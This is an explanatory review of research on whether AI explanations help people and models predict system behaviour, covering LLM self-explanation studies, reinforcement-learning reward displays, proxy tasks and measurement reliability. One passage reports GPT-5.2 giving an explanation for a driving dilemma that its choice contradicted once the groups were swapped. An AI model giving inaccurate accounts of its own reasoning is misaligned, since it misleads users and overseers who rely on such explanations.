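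In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that rise may have come from seeing the same question twice. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample gives little power to detect small effects, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

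The volunteers' written reasons help explain the modest gain. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Volunteers were unsure when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

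The result also depended on how the researchers produced the new questions. When they added background facts to the original question, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 54%. Some questions also test knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, discuss a model that answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a person also needs to know what weight the model would give for the bill. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, likewise suggest that the test suits tasks based on skill, such as summarising news, better than tasks based on knowledge, such as giving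 medical suggestions.

### Models in place of people

Many recent studies replace the human predictor with another language model, which is cheaper and allows far larger tests. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most asked for a yes/no judgement about a person's profile, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the second profile differed from the first in one or two details. Five other models made the predictions. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations delivered:

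normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it has produced 10 of the possible 30 points, a gain of about 33%. On this scale, the 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained about 5%, although the questions were too different for a close comparison.

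About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result, for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts rather than routine judgements about profiles. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help five predictor models. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The choice of cases may again explain much of the difference in results.

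How much explanations help a model predict the system is poor evidence of how much they help people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for the volunteers. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would match 50% of the time. A model's gain from an explanation shows that the explanation contains useful information, but not that people can use it.

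## Taking several measures from the same users

Tests of how well users can describe a system and how well they can predict it sometimes disagree about who has the better mental model, even though someone who understands the system well should be able to do both. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which different methods gave similar results, but also a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. Berry and Broadbent found that people could control an industrial process well while understanding it poorly. A study that takes only one measure could therefore miss a real improvement, or report one that another measure would not confirm.

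### Descriptions and predictions of the same agent

The Oregon State team took both measures in the 124-person experiment that came before its StarCraft II studies (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*). Participants without AI training saw 14 decisions by an agent in a simple strategy game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of four areas and must attack an object in one of them, such as a fort. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

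Before each of the agent's decisions, participants clicked on the object they expected it to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what it did and, in three of the four groups, an explanation. Because the explanation came after the prediction, nobody could infer the answer from it, as participants may have done in many of the image studies. After the last decision, everyone wrote a description of how the agent worked.

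One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. The saliency maps showed how much the agent's expected rewards depended on features such as each object's health and size. The reward bars showed the expected rewards, divided into six types, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or for damaging a friendly one. A separate neural network estimated each type, and the agent chose the target with the highest total.

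Suppose the agent predicts that attacking a large fort will gain 120 points from damage to enemies and lose 50 from damage to friends, while attacking a small fort will gain 80 and lose 20. It attacks the large fort because the total is higher, 70 compared with 60. A display of the totals would show only that the large fort scores slightly higher. The bars also show that choosing it means more damage to friends in exchange for more damage to enemies.

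The researchers scored the written descriptions with 18 codes. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the full rubric, which includes these items:

| What the participant wrote about the agent | Points |
|---|---|
| It follows a consistent policy | 25 |
| It maximises its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | 25 |
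| It generally prefers large targets | 12.5 |
| It generally prefers healthy targets | 12.5 |
| It expects penalties that it will not receive | 10 extra |
| It picks off weak targets | 5 deducted |
| It tries to preserve itself | 15 deducted |

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw none (F = 8.369, p = .005). The published figures imply an average difference of about 23 points. Neither explanation alone significantly improved the descriptions.

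The predictions gave no such clear result. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved during the session. At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. The saliency group was the most accurate at five of the 14 decisions, and the two groups with reward bars together led at only five. A researcher who had collected only descriptions would have recommended showing both explanations, even though the predictions gave little reason to recommend either.

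### Why the two measures disagreed

Anderson and colleagues suspect that people with both explanations had too much to take in. This group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. One person in the group wrote that it was "confusing all around". The design may have contributed to the overload, because this group could see four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group saw only one. Overload is a plausible cause of bad predictions made under time pressure, but it doesn't explain why the same people went on to write the best descriptions.

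The answers at decision 6 suggest another cause. One person who had seen no explanations correctly predicted the target because it had "the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". Someone who had seen both explanations chose the wrong target, partly because they thought the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). The rubric rewards the second belief and penalises the first, because the agent generally prefers healthy targets. Decision 6 was apparently an exception. A person who knows the general rule can mispredict an exception that someone with a worse rule gets right by luck.

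Knowing a correct rule may not be enough to make a prediction. A user who knows that the agent maximises its score also needs to know roughly how it weighs each type of reward to work out which of four targets has the highest total. Dodge and colleagues later concluded that interpreting an AI and predicting it are different learning goals that need different measures.

The rubric may also have favoured people who had seen the reward bars. It gave 25 points for saying that the agent maximises its score, and participants had learned in the tutorial that the bars were "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". Anyone who remembered this had most of what they needed to earn those points. Of the 62 people who saw the bars, 36 said that the agent maximises its score, compared with 10 of the 62 who did not see them. That difference is worth about 10 points on average, out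 of a total advantage of roughly 14 points, assuming that scores varied as much across all four groups as they did in the comparison above. Most of the apparent benefit of the bars could therefore have come from one statement that the display had practically supplied.

That statement is still true, and a person who learns it from an explanation has learned something. But the score doesn't show who could apply the idea and who could only repeat it.

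There is some evidence that the reward bars taught people more than a phrase, and that they could use what they learned on a new case. The agent ignored enemy tanks, even ones attacking a friendly city, unless a tank was the only enemy. Most people found this counterintuitive, and 77% mispredicted one of the decisions involving it. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, the two groups with reward bars predicted best. One participant in these groups explained that destroying an enemy base earns more than destroying a tank.

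The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's estimates. During training, the agent sometimes made random moves, including attacks on its friends, and its estimates came to include the resulting penalties. They still included those penalties after training, when the agent no longer made random moves. Only eight of the 62 people who saw the estimates noticed the flaw. Nobody in the other groups did, but they had little chance because they never saw the estimates. Predictions alone would not have revealed who had noticed, because a person can predict what an agent will do without realising that its estimates are wrong.

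Reward bars may also have distracted people from details on the map that they needed. People who saw only the bars mentioned the current state of the game in an average of 9.1 of their 14 written reasons, compared with 11.6 for people who saw no explanations. Instead, the people who saw only the bars often tried to imagine what the next set of bars would look like.

These results compare groups, and Anderson and colleagues do not report whether the individuals who wrote the best descriptions also made the best predictions. They also took the two measures at different times. People made their first prediction before seeing any explanation, but wrote their description after seeing all 14. Several predictions did little to separate good mental models from bad ones. Nearly everyone got decision 5 right because there was only one enemy to attack, and every group did worse than random guessing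 on decisions 10 and 12. A fairer comparison would ask for the description first and then test predictions on a larger set of new cases, including typical decisions and exceptions.

### Ratings, predictions and real decisions

Most people use an AI system to help them make a decision, not to predict what the system will do. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether the same explanations work best for both tasks. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgements of whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained some answers by showing four similar meals and others by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

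In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer after seeing the explanation and the true fat content. In the other, participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and its explanations to help. Everyone in these two groups used both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
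| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI erred: similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred: ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The prediction task did not show that either explanation was more useful. In the decision task, people overcame the AI's errors 15 percentage points more often when they saw similar meals, yet most of them preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. A designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the ingredient lists, which left people more exposed to the AI's errors.

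The evidence about ratings is stronger than the evidence about predictions because the same people gave the ratings and made the decisions. Buçinca and colleagues recruited separate participants for the prediction task, so their study cannot show whether people who predict an AI well also make better decisions with it. Each person also saw only about three errors with each kind of explanation. But the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

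They suggest that the tasks differ in how much attention people pay. In this design, people have to study the AI's explanation to predict what it will do, but people judging a meal can simply accept the recommendation. A small follow-up study fits this account. Eight of 11 people who made the same decisions while thinking aloud preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If so, think-aloud studies and prediction tasks may both overstate how much ordinary users learn from an explanation.

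Even an accurate mental model may not lead to good decisions. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it too much and made more errors, yet also formed a more accurate mental model of what it could do. Both can happen because someone can know that a system is usually right and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

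The order of cases therefore matters as well as the mix. Anderson and colleagues kept the comparison between groups fair by showing everyone the same decisions in the same order, but a different order might have produced different mental models in all four groups.

### Satisfaction has the better-tested scale

Although satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding, Hoffman and colleagues tested their satisfaction scale more thoroughly than any of their methods for eliciting mental models. They asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each of nine statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, which many people found confusing. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how consistently people respond to a scale's items, and values near 1 indicate high consistency.

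Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones, which were sparse and contained errors. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference fell just short of statistical significance. These tests suggest that the scale measures satisfaction consistently.

The same paper lists methods for measuring mental models, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, but offers no comparable tests. One practical reason is that a test of someone's mental model needs new questions and correct answers for every system. The satisfaction statements have a blank for the system's name, so researchers can reuse them almost anywhere.

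Without such tests, it is hard to know what a disagreement between two measures means. Chance affects every score, and it makes two measures look less closely related than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose descriptions have a reliability of 0.7 and predictions 0.5. Even if both measured the same thing, the correlation between them would be only about 0.59. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that describing and predicting are different skills. To avoid this mistake, studies need to report the reliability of each measure, for example by checking whether people who do well on half of the prediction cases also do well on the other half.

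### Can performance stand in for the mental model?

The same problem affects Hoffman and colleagues' proposal to use performance as a proxy for the mental model if the two agree in 10 to 12 people. This would save a lot of work, but the sample is too small to justify it.

Suppose researchers test 12 people and find a correlation of 0.6 between the quality of their mental models and their performance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one. With 10 people, the interval would include zero. With 100, it would run from about 0.46 to 0.71. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest comparing the best performers with the worst, which can help researchers see what good performers know. But leaving out the people in the middle tends to make the relationship look stronger than it is.

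A larger sample alone would not be enough, because careful people may write better descriptions and make better decisions whatever explanations they see. The two measures would then correlate even if explanations improved only one of them. Before using performance as a substitute for measuring mental models, researchers would need to show that explanations improve performance when, and only when, they improve people's mental models. That means testing several explanations alongside a group that sees none, and taking both measures from everyone.

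A sample of 10 to 12 is still useful for discovering what people misunderstand, and those misunderstandings can become questions in a larger study.

### Attempts at a shared design

Researchers at the 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl tried to produce study designs that others could reuse. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well users think they understand a system and how well they actually do. Comparing the two shows who is overconfident and might rely on the system too much, and who is underconfident and might ignore it. They note that researchers have done little work on scales for self-reported understanding, as distinct from satisfaction or trust. They also advise analysing performance on individual questions rather than adding up the correct answers. In the Oregon State experiment, a single average would have hidden the decisions where explanations helped or did harm.

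At the seminar, Timo Speith, who had reviewed how researchers classify evaluation methods, argued that they should distinguish between understanding an explanation, understanding an output and understanding the model. This distinction is relevant to the Oregon State rubric because a participant who repeats what the reward bars display has shown an understanding of the explanation, but not necessarily of the model.

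In one of the seminar's sample designs, nurses choose which of several patients should get the only free intensive care bed. Each nurse first decides alone, then sees an AI's ranking of the patients and can change the decision. One group sees only the ranking, and two others also see different kinds of explanation. The researchers would record the nurses' decisions, how far they followed the AI, and their ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding. They would report results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, which removes much of the case-mix problem.

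The weakest part of the design is its test of the nurses' mental models, an optional prediction task at the end. Nurses in the explanation groups would see the AI's explanation before predicting its ranking. One of the proposed explanations describes what would have to change for the AI to rank patient B above patient A, so anyone who reads it can tell that the AI ranked A higher. Asking the nurses to predict rankings for new patients, without explanations, would better test what they had learned about the AI.
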